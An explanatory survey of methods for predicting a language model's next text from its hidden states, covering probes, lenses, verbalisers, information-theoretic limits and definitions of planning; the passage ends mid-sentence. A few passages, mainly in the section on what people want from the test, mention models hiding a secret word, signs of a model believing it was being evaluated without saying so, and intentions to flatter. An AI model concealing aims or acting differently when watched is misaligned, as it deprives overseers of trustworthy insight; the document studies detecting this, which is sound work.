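# Predicting a language model's next text from its hidden states, as a test of what those states encode

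## How the test works

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. In doing so it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, or activations, and nobody can tell what information they hold by looking at them. To test this, researchers can give a hidden state to a separate predictor, withhold the text it came from, and check how well the predictor forecasts what the model writes next. A good forecast means the state held information relevant to the later text. The state may already encode that text, or the predictor may only have worked out the earlier text from the state and guessed from there. The main difficulty with the method is telling these two cases apart.

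### From prefix to next word

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector of 1,600 numbers and passes the vector through 48 layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each token position the "residual stream". Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

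Information also moves between tokens, through components called attention heads. These read from the residual stream of one token and write to that of another, always from earlier tokens to later ones. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Madison Square Garden is located in". The last token is a preposition, but after a few layers the vector at "in" can hold a good deal of information about a sports arena. A hidden state is the vector at one position after one layer, such as the one at "in" after layer 14. The text so far is the prefix, and whatever the model writes next is the continuation.

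According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the residual stream at the first layer encodes little more than which token is present. At the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed "unembedding" matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the most likely next token is "New". The model can take the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). In sampling, a temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation at the new position.

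So the model computes "York" in a separate step, at the position of "New", where attention again gives it access to the whole prefix. Neither this procedure nor the basic training objective requires it to have worked out "York" one step earlier. The training loss is the sum, over positions in existing text, of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) point out in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that each term depends only on the immediate prediction, so it is not obvious why a state should contain preparation for later tokens.

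Sometimes, though, the next token depends on a later one. Choosing between "a" and "an" requires some idea of the following word, and *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) found that late-layer states at this choice predict that word. Some models are also trained to predict several tokens at once, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares them with ordinary models.

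### The five steps

The test involves a target model, whose hidden states it examines, and a reader, which is any method that turns a hidden state into a prediction.

1. Run the target model on a prefix and copy its hidden state at one position and one layer.
2. Hide the prefix from the reader.
3. Have the reader predict the continuation from the hidden state.
4. Let the target model write its continuation from the full prefix.
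5. Score how well the prediction matches what the target model wrote.

Suppose the reader receives only the vector at "in" and returns "New York City". Recovering "York" is more informative than recovering "New", which the model is about to produce from that position, because the model does not need "York" yet. But a reader that has recovered "New" could predict "York" from common patterns in English, so Pal and colleagues compared their readers with a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. Hiding the prefix in step 2 also removes less information than it seems to, because the target model computed the vector from the prefix. If the vector recorded only the arena's name and that a location comes next, any reader that has learned the location of Madison Square Garden could still return "New York City".

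Step 4 requires on-policy text, meaning text that the target model itself generates. Text written by a person, such as a web page, may continue very differently from how the model would have continued it. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, therefore had their target model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, generate up to a million texts. Pal and colleagues instead drew passages from the Pile, a large collection of existing text, and kept only positions where their target model, GPT-J-6B, correctly predicted the next token. This ensures that the human text and the model's choice agree for at least one token, but it also skews the test set towards predictable text.

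Sampling also makes the test noisy, because one prefix can lead to many continuations and the prediction is checked against only the one that was sampled. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) drew ten responses per prompt from models that reason in writing before they answer, and recorded whether each response showed a given behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request. Depending on the model and the dataset, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes. In one case the chance of compliance was 70% when the response opened with "Okay, so I need to" and 40% when it opened with "Alright, so I need to". The choice between those openings is random, so it can't be predicted from a hidden state that precedes it.

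Greedy decoding removes the randomness, along with alternatives that the model would often have written. The other remedy is to sample repeatedly and change what the reader predicts. Kortukov and colleagues have the reader predict the probability of a behaviour across resampled responses. In *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026), the reader forecasts either the average of the hidden states that the model will compute while it answers or a distribution over such averages, with several sampled answers per prompt as the reference.

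### Scoring a prediction

The strictest way to score a prediction is to require the exact token. Pal and colleagues use Precision@k, which counts a success when the reader's top token is among the k tokens that the target model rates most likely. This kind of score is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it gives no credit for "Manhattan" when the model wrote "New York" and full credit for every correctly predicted comma. It is nearly useless for a whole paragraph, because the same content can be worded in many ways.

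Log-loss gives partial credit for near misses and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the token that actually appeared. If that token was "York", the loss is 1 bit for a reader that gave it a probability of one half, and about 6.6 bits for one that gave it 1 in 100. Pal and colleagues report a related score, surprisal, which measures how improbable the reader's top token is under the target model. Both scores depend on particular tokens, and an average over many tokens can hide whether the reader predicted the subject of the text or only its grammar.

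For longer continuations, researchers usually compare meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures their similarity. The scores are hard to interpret without reference points, which Pochinkov and colleagues provide. Their two readers, predicting the next paragraph from the state at a paragraph break, scored 0.43 and 0.55. Text that the model generated from a blank prompt scored 0.20, and new text that it generated from the full prefix scored 0.82. When the model was given a blank prompt plus the first five tokens of the true paragraph, it scored 0.50, about as well as the readers. Embedding similarity mostly tracks topic, so two paragraphs on kidney disease can score high even if they disagree on the facts.

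A language model acting as judge can look for specifics, because the researcher writes a rubric that tells it what to grade. Pochinkov and colleagues graded subject and detail separately for two readers, and a different reader did better on each. One was a trained linear map into the embedding space of a text autoencoder, and the other transplanted the state into a blank prompt. The linear map placed 76% of its paragraphs in at least a related general domain, compared with 43% for the transplant. But 15% of the transplant's paragraphs met the standard of shared details with some supporting facts, compared with 3% for the linear map. The judge's grades depend on the wording of the rubric, and it can grade fluent, generic text too highly. Scores also shouldn't be measured against 100%, since only 79% of the paragraphs that the target model regenerated from the full prefix met the same standard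 for detail.

### The readers

In 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, the simplest precursor of today's readers, in *interpreting GPT*. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the model and applies the final unembedding step directly, skipping the remaining layers. In GPT-2, some early layers gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right type, and still later ones gave something close to the final prediction. After the words "model with 175", intermediate layers favoured "million", but the final prediction was a comma. The true next word was "billion". The method needs no training, but it targets only the next token, and nostalgebraist warned that the states probably hold information it cannot show.

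The logit lens also works poorly on some models. In one example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. Training a small correction for each layer fixed this. A more recent variant, the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, comes closer to the present test. It measures how a small change in a state shifts the model's outputs at that position and all later ones, averages this effect over a thousand prompts, and lists the words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

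A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on pairs of hidden states and labels. Pal and colleagues trained a linear map from the hidden state at one position to the final-layer state at the next. In the phrase "in New York", applying the map at "in" should give a vector that the model's own unembedding step decodes as "York". Labels can also be much coarser than a token. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) uses linear readouts to predict attributes of the next event in a story. A linear probe can do little computation of its own, so its success is easier to attribute to information in the hidden state. But a probe tests only for the information its labels describe, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews evidence that probes, especially more complex ones, may memorise their training data instead of detecting what the state contains.

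A transplant uses a language model, often the target model itself, as the reader. The experimenter runs it on an unrelated prompt such as "Please, tell me something about", replaces the hidden state at the last token with the one from "in", and checks whether the output mentions New York City. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) generalised the procedure so that the experimenter can choose the prompt, the layer and the model that receives the state, which can be a different, more capable one. Because the reader doesn't see the original text, it gets no information from the prefix beyond what the state carries. However, the layers after the insertion point still run, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that they can add information the state did not contain.

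A verbaliser is a language model that, unlike the model in a plain transplant, is trained to take in activations and write text about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert activations at placeholder tokens in a prompt and follow them with a question in ordinary English. As part of its training, the verbaliser predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the text that produced the activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use no labelled answers. They train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description, and they reward descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. Verbalisers can express far more than a probe can, but they also have far more knowledge of their own, including the location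 of Madison Square Garden, and their descriptions sometimes contain made-up details.

### What people want from it

Part of the test's appeal is that if the states in the middle of a long chain of reasoning show where it is heading, a monitor can act before the model does. Kortukov and colleagues used probes on intermediate steps to identify the likelier of two behaviours with 64% to 91% accuracy, and they used such forecasts to choose among candidate sentences while the model was still writing.

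Researchers also hope to find aims and beliefs that a model does not state. Karvonen and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, and their verbaliser sometimes named the word. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that the model believed it was being evaluated when its text did not mention this. Neither case fits the five steps neatly, because the hidden content never appears in the continuation, which leaves nothing to compare the reader's output with in step 5. Researchers can, however, check a reader's predictions of ordinary text against the actual text before they trust it to find hidden content.

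A successful prediction could support claims of different strengths. The weakest is that the state encodes the later text, meaning that a probe can predict "York" better with the hidden state at "in" than without it. A stronger claim is that the model uses this information, so that removing it from that state would make the model less likely to produce "York" later. Belinkov stresses that a probe's accuracy cannot establish the stronger claim, because the researcher trains the probe separately and the model may not use the information the probe finds.

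The strongest claim is that the model has a plan or an intention. Researchers disagree about what would count as one. Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as having decodable information about later text. Kortukov and colleagues cite a definition from Hanna and Ameisen that also requires the representation to influence the words leading up to the planned one. For example, the model would have to write "New" partly because "York" was to follow.

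## What predictive accuracy can and cannot prove

The target model computes each hidden state from the text so far and its learned weights. If the weights are fixed, any information the state contains about later text is already present in the text so far. A predictor may still do better with the state than with the text, because the model has already partly interpreted the text. Accurate prediction from the state is therefore weak evidence of what the state encodes unless it is compared with the accuracy of a predictor given only the text.

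### The state holds no more than the text

The entropy of the continuation, H(Y), measures its uncertainty in bits and is the lowest average log-loss that any predictor can reach without any input. H(Y|X) is the lowest average log-loss that any predictor can reach after seeing the prefix X. The difference is the mutual information, I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), the number of bits of information that the prefix gives about the continuation.

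With fixed weights, the hidden state h is a function of X. The model then draws Y with probabilities that depend only on X, using fresh randomness that has no connection to h. Someone who already has X therefore learns nothing more about Y from h, or in symbols, I(Y;h|X) = 0. The chain rule of information theory splits what X and h jointly give about Y in two ways:

I(Y;X) + I(Y;h|X) = I(Y;h) + I(Y;X|h)

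The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right can't be negative, so

I(Y;h) ≤ I(Y;X).

Under the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot increase the information it carries about something else. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this to BERT, an earlier language model, and proved that its representations of a sentence contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, provided that no two sentences share a representation. They called the theorem cynical because it settles how much grammatical information the representations contain before anyone trains a probe.

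*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of that condition for the transformers that generate text today. If the initial weights are random, any two different prompts give different states at the last token with probability one, and this stays true after any finite number of training steps. The proof treats the squared distance between the two states as a smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It can't be zero everywhere, because at least one choice of weights gives the two prompts different states. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), a paper on leaks from stored activations, describes such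 states as a "functionally lossless copy" of the user's input.

The theorem assumes unlimited numerical precision, so it can fail when numbers are rounded. A vector of 1,600 numbers stored at 16 bits each has at most 2^25,600 possible values, which is fewer than the number of possible texts of about 1,640 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The theorem also doesn't make the text easy to recover. The reconstruction algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues requires the states at every position, and recovery from a single vector is guaranteed only in principle.

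Where the theorem holds, the last hidden state h identifies the prefix X, so I(Y;h), the information h carries about the later text Y, equals I(Y;X). The theorem also holds for untrained networks. A predictor with unlimited computation could therefore recover the prefix from the last state of a transformer with random weights and forecast what a different, trained model would write next. Its success would show only that the random network had received the prefix.

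### When the reader does not know the weights

The derivation above holds the weights fixed, so it applies to a reader that has learned all it can about one model. Suppose instead that a model has two versions, and the reader doesn't know which one it faces. When a user asks the model what it would like to drink, one version always answers "tea" and the other always answers "coffee". The text up to that point is the same for both versions, so it gives no information about which answer will follow. If the two versions have different hidden states at that point, the state can give a full bit of information about the answer.

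h now depends on both X and the unknown weights θ, and I(Y;h|X) can be as large as I(Y;θ|X), the information that the weights give about the continuation beyond the text. Information available from the model's internals but not from the input text is called privileged information. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, define the term more strictly, also excluding anything a user could learn by prompting the model. They created facts of this kind by training target models on biographies of invented people. A question about one of these people contains a name, but the answer is only in the weights.

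An ordinary prompt doesn't reveal the hidden aims a model was trained to have, so the model's hidden states can help predict text that depends on those aims. This advantage shrinks as a text-only predictor trains on more of the model's answers. After a hundred answers, the predictor can learn that the model tends to say "tea", for example, and predict that answer without the hidden states. A fair text-only baseline must therefore train on the target model's own outputs, just as the activation reader does.

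A text-only reader could even be a copy of the target model run on the prefix. Pochinkov and colleagues in effect tested this reader by regenerating paragraphs from the full prefix. The results were much closer to the original paragraphs than those from readers given only the hidden state.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Real readers have limited computation, so the hidden state can be more useful to them than the text. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted messages. In standard information theory, an encrypted message carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted one, because unlimited computation could break the code. But the encrypted message is nearly useless to anyone who can't break it.

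Their repair is to name the set of predictors that the reader may use. They call this set V a predictive family, and it might contain, for example, all linear classifiers. Entropy then becomes the lowest average log-loss that a member of V can reach:

H_V(Y|X) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the outcome y after seeing x. Usable information is the improvement over the best that V can do with no input:

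I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The predictor family V must include predictors that ignore their input, so that extra input never makes the best available prediction worse. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For smaller families, usable information can violate the data-processing inequality, so computation can create it.

Suppose a model answers in French if the user either writes in French or asks it to switch languages, but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear classifier given these two facts as zeros and ones can't get its log-loss below 1 bit, because neither fact alone predicts the answer's language and a linear classifier can't represent "exactly one of the two". If the model has already computed the language and stored it along one direction of its hidden state h, the same classifier can use h to eliminate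 that bit of loss. The two facts already determine everything in h, but the classifier does better with h because the model has done a step that the classifier can't.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that an arbitrary number unique to each sentence would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation has. They conclude that probes were never meant to estimate mutual information. The choice of V, the set of functions a probe may use, is a hypothesis about the form in which the model stores something. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related measure, the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data, and likewise finds that computation can create information.

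### What the state adds to the text

Researchers usually compare a hidden state with a baseline, such as a numerical representation of the text, by training a probe on each and subtracting the baseline's score from the state's. This can mislead when the two encode different information. Hewitt and colleagues describe a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when it is not the usual one for that word. A probe on the word alone predicts the usual cases and scores higher, so the difference is negative even though the representation contains the information the word lacks.

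In conditional probing, both probes get the baseline. One receives B joined to the state, and the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros:

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

If performance is negative log-loss, the difference estimates the usable information that h adds to B:

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, h)

In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, simple subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. But using conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues found that only the part already available from the word itself fades, and the part that depends on context remains.

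For the prediction test, B should represent the whole prefix, and the result is only as good as that representation. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* compares probes on activations with probes on embeddings of the text up to exactly the same character. It counts a win only if the activations beat two different text representations, and it claims only an advantage over those two. This method subtracts the score for B alone from the score for h alone. If h alone beats B, then in principle B and h together must also beat B, but the two together may beat B even when h alone doesn't.

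*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) adds hidden states to a baseline that predicts whether a language model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The score is the probability that the predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The baseline, which combines predictors that don't use hidden states, scored 0.705, and adding hidden states raised this to 0.772. The interval around the gain runs from −0.001 to 0.137, so the true gain could be zero. A predictor fitted to the model's output uncertainty alone scored 0.727, which suggests that the baseline could have been stronger.

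The baseline also has to be given as much text as the model has processed. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would intervene or abstain. The probes beat a classifier trained on the words of the prompt by a modest margin before the model reasoned in writing, and by a wide margin afterward. The paper concludes that information about the decision builds up during reasoning. But the model had processed its own written reasoning by then, while the classifier still had only the prompt, so a classifier that was also given the reasoning might have done as well as the probes.

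### A worked example

Suppose a model answers every prompt with A or B. On half of the prompts it picks A with probability 0.7, and on the other half it picks B with probability 0.7. A and B are equally common overall, so a reader that sees nothing faces 1 bit of uncertainty. A reader that knows exactly which kind of prompt it has still can't predict the random draw, and its log-loss is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits.

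No reader can exceed 70% accuracy on average, whatever information it has, because its best guess is always the likelier answer. The prompt contains only about 0.12 bits of information about the answer.

Suppose a text-only reader reaches 0.93 bits, and the same reader reaches 0.90 bits when it also has h. The table converts these figures to accuracy, assuming each reader sorts the prompts into the two kinds with some errors and gives well-calibrated probabilities.

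| Reader | Log-loss | Accuracy | Prompts sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing | 1.00 bits | 50% | 50% |
| Text only | 0.93 bits | 65% | 88% |
| Text and hidden state | 0.90 bits | 68% | 96% |
| Best possible | 0.88 bits | 70% | 100% |

The reader in the third row gained 0.10 of the 0.12 available bits, but the text-only reader had already gained 0.07, so only 0.03 bits come from h. Reporting the third row alone would omit this comparison. Even the 0.03 depends on the text-only reader. If longer training lowered its loss to 0.90 bits, h might add nothing.

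The ceiling, which is the highest accuracy any reader could reach, matters as much as the baseline. Here an accuracy of 68% is almost at the ceiling. The two readers' scores differ by only three points, but using the state removes about two thirds of the remaining sorting errors. If a reader scored 80% on a large test set, the most likely explanation would be a leak, such as a state copied after the model had begun its answer. In a real experiment, researchers don't know the 0.7 in advance and have to estimate it by sampling many answers to each prompt. With greedy decoding, the prompt fully determines the answer, so the lowest possible loss falls to 0 bits and the ceiling rises to 100%.

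### Readers that work out the future themselves

A probe can also succeed because of what it learns in its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) checked for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving every distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and training probes to predict these tags. Each word kept the same tag wherever it appeared. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

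A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence about the representation, because the network could learn almost any labelling.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that a probe's log-loss can only underestimate the information in a representation, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. In their view, learning the task and finding the information are the same thing, and selectivity only favours probes that are bad at memorising. They are right if the goal is to estimate mutual information. But for predicting continuations, a perfect estimate of I(Y;h) would mostly confirm what is already known from theory, that the state contains what the text contains. Pimentel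 and colleagues also suggested studying how easily a reader can extract the information, and restricting the reader to a family V is one way to do that.

Control tasks work best when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a state from a model's written reasoning into another run will help the model. Whether the patch helps depends on where in the reasoning the state comes from, so a probe could score well just by detecting the state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

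Random labels are less useful when a verbaliser has knowledge of its own. A verbaliser that answers "New York" from memory learned where Madison Square Garden is before the experiment, so it doesn't have to memorise anything from the probe's training data. It could succeed on real labels and fail on random ones, and so look perfectly selective even though its answers came from memory. Li and colleagues found that verbalisers that had learned facts about invented people reported those facts even when given the hidden states of a target model that had never learned them.

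A control task can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a pretrained language model as the probe, and it scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. For a probe that is itself a pretrained language model, a more informative test is to give it the text in place of the hidden state and compare the results.

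Another option is to do without a reader trained on labels. *Internal Planning in Language Models* compresses groups of hidden states into a small set of codes and counts how often each code for the prefix occurs with each code for the later text. These counts are used to calculate the mutual information between the codes, which measures how strongly they are related. Avoiding a trained reader removes one source of error, but a prefix and a continuation that are both about kidneys will have related codes whether or not the model planned the continuation. The paper therefore uses mutual information only for comparisons within one setting, not as a direct measure of planning.

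### What counts as a plan

Pochinkov and colleagues treat decodable information about later text as planning, so that they can test by experiment whether a model plans without asking whether it plans as a person does. They acknowledge that a complex probe might use correlations to infer plans that are not there.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reject the definition of planning as having hidden states that predict later text. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is easy to predict many steps ahead, but it needs only the last number to produce the next. A random network is a stronger counterexample, because its states identify the text so far, and a strong enough probe could use them to predict another model's continuation. If the definition also required a limited probe and a comparison with a text-only baseline, it would measure how much of the work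 of predicting the later text the model has already done. Even then, it would not show whether the model did this work for the next word and it happens to help with later ones ("breadcrumbs"), or did it in advance for the later words ("pre-caching").

Hanna and Ameisen require two causal conditions instead. The model's internal representation of a later word or concept must cause the model to produce it, and the same representation must cause the model to write a context that leads up to it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the first condition is met. The second is met only if the representation also causes the model to write "is", which is unlikely, since "is" would follow whatever the capital was. A model meets both conditions if its representation of "accountant" causes it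 to write "an" and then "accountant".

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn a similar idea into a procedure. They use features, which are directions in the activations that a separate network (a sparse autoencoder) has learned to pick out. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it satisfies two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** when the researchers apply the unembedding matrix to the feature's direction, the later token is among the top results.
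- **Precursor influence:** when they subtract the feature from the residual stream and let the model write again, the next token changes, at least one token between it and the later token changes, and the later token disappears.

In one coding task, Gemma-2-2B had to sort a list by the second item of each entry. Just before the model wrote a comma, a feature already pointed to the "1" that it would write eight tokens later to select that item. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the "1".

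The causal criteria handle the counting model and the Texas example well, but they can give false positives. Changing the next token may change the rest of the text, so the later token may no longer appear even if the feature mattered only for that next token. Requiring the feature to point to the later token helps, but Nainani and colleagues found features that pointed to one relevant token and several unrelated ones. Intervening on random features is a useful check. Hanna and Ameisen found that boosting the features for the planned word helped models choose the right article, while boosting random features did not.

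The criteria also miss things that many people would call a plan. Suppose a model has settled on "no" but always opens with "The answer is". The decision doesn't affect the opening words, so it isn't a plan under either causal definition. Nainani and colleagues' procedure also tests for specific tokens, and an intention to flatter the user or avoid a subject may not correspond to any one token. They could label only 24 of the 60 coding tasks they analysed, 13 as planning and 11 as improvising. They set aside ambiguous cases, such as those where the later token was already in the prompt or where suppressing a feature produced nonsense.

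Whether a model counts as planning depends on the definition used. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in all three model families they studied, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information. All three families therefore plan their rhymes under Pochinkov and colleagues' definition, though most of the models don't under a causal one. Decodability is enough for a monitor that only needs to warn of what is coming. A claim about what the model intends requires causal evidence, and the two causal definitions suit single words better than broader aims.

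### Why a failed prediction does not prove absence

If every state identifies its prefix, a reader's failure shows only that this reader, with this much training data, couldn't extract the information, not that the state lacks it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a state can have high mutual information with the outcome but almost no usable information for a linear reader, because the information is stored in a tangled form.

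*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) tests whether probes on the last token of a prompt can predict which ingredients a model will avoid in the dish it is about to describe. Guessing from how often the model avoided each ingredient gave 77.4% accuracy, and the best probe was 6.4 points better. But when the researchers asked the model which ingredients it would use, its answers predicted its behaviour with 87.8% accuracy, so the probes had missed something the model could compute. This doesn't prove that the original state contained the missing information in a ready-made form, because the model did further computation to answer the question. Comparing linear probes with small neural networks, as the paper does, can show whether a more flexible probe finds more, but if both fail, we still don't know whether the information was there.

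A prediction may also fail because the probe reads the wrong hidden state. Later tokens can use attention to retrieve information from any earlier position, so no single vector has to contain everything about the continuation. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode an outline of a whole text from the state just after the prompt, 54% of the results matched the subject at least moderately, but only 24% shared even minimal details. They concluded that the model either doesn't plan at that scale or doesn't store the plan in a linearly decodable way. The model could also spread the plan over many tokens, as they acknowledge, or work out the details later.

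A negative result is more informative if the same reader, trained on the same amount of data, can recover something of similar complexity that the state is known to hold, such as the subject of the previous paragraph. That success rules out a broken or badly undertrained reader. The negative result still applies only to one family of readers at the layers and positions tested, and a different reader may find what this one missed.

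## Why next-token training leaves traces of later text

Training scores a language model only on how well it predicts the next token, yet Pal and colleagues recovered some later tokens from the hidden states of GPT-J-6B. "Planning" may be a fair description if the model computed that information to help predict the later tokens. But the information could also be a by-product of predicting the next token, in which case later tokens could be recovered just as well from a model that doesn't plan.

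### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues proposed two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes features at one token because they will help predict later tokens, even if they don't help predict the next one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that best predict the next token also help with later ones, and later positions retrieve them through attention. For example, at the last token of "Madison Square Garden is located in", a feature for the city helps predict "New" and then "York", so it is a breadcrumb. If the model also retrieved the arena's opening year at that token, because texts about buildings often mention it a sentence later, that would be pre-caching.

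Each term of the training loss scores a single prediction, but attention gives training a way to reward pre-caching. When the model predicts "York", it reads from the vector at "in", so reducing the loss on "York" also changes how the model computes that vector. Let θ_i be the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓ_j the average loss on the prediction made at position j. The gradient, which tells training how to change the weights, is

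∇ℓ = Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

The terms with j = i improve each position's own prediction. The terms with j > i, which encourage pre-caching, change the computation at one position to improve later predictions.

Myopic training removes the terms with j > i. The model still attends to earlier positions, but training treats the earlier states as fixed inputs, so gradients from later losses don't pass through them. A myopic model can still use breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching. The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary model, and it measures how much pre-caching can help on a given kind of data.

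### What myopic models lose

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues built a task that requires it. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output

y_n = z_n · Σ_{i=1}^{10} sin(10·x_{n−i}) + (1 − z_n) · x_n

When the switch is 0, the model only has to repeat the current number. When the switch is 1, it has to add up the sines of the previous ten numbers. A small two-layer transformer can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up later. The sine of the current number is useless for the current output, so a model that stores it is pre-caching.

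The ordinary models did store sin(10·x_n). A linear probe recovered it from the state after the first layer, and the probe can't have computed the sine itself, because x_n and sin(10·x_n) are almost uncorrelated. This happened even at p = 0.01, when there is a 90% chance that the model will never need a given sine. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. The ordinary models had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, and the myopic ones between 0.97 and 1.26.

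On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 (in natural-log units), the myopic model 3.40, and a model that could see only the current token 5.33. The myopic model had no incentive to prepare for later tokens, yet it got about 94% of the ordinary model's improvement from context. It did better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage and worse after that.

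A small gap shows that a model could do nearly as well without pre-caching, but a particular model might still pre-cache a lot. Wu and colleagues therefore trained another model that received its earlier states from the frozen ordinary model and only had to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later predictions raised the ordinary model's loss on immediate ones by only about 0.02.

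In the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upward. Wu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do and that pre-caching matters more in larger ones. The Pythia result is harder to interpret than the GPT-2 result because the myopic training started from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way and may have kept features that pre-caching had produced. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, so the experiment can't show whether a model prepares for text several paragraphs away.

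The gap also depends on the kind of text. When Wu and colleagues trained models to multiply, they padded the numbers with zeros, which are so easy to predict that the model can use those positions for other work. Padding five-digit numbers to ten digits instead of five improved the ordinary model but reduced the myopic model's accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%. Small models can also have a large gap on prose. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained four-layer models on simple children's stories and got losses of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The two studies differ in data and length of training, so their gaps aren't directly comparable, but small models clearly don't always have a small gap.

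### Three routes for the training signal

A third possibility, besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs, is what Rofin and colleagues call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. Suppose that predicting the next word at the end of a clause depends on whether a bracket is still open. Once the model has learned to track this, the same weights may track it at every token, including tokens where it makes no difference to the next word. The information would then be present at those tokens because the weights are shared, not because the model computed it there for later use.

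Rofin and colleagues split the training gradient accordingly. Take the state r at position i and layer k. Let L_j be the loss on the prediction made at position j, and let L_j^sg be the same loss with a "stop-gradient" at r, which keeps the value of r but prevents the training signal from passing through it. The difference between the gradients of L_j and L_j^sg is the part of the signal that passes through r. The three components are

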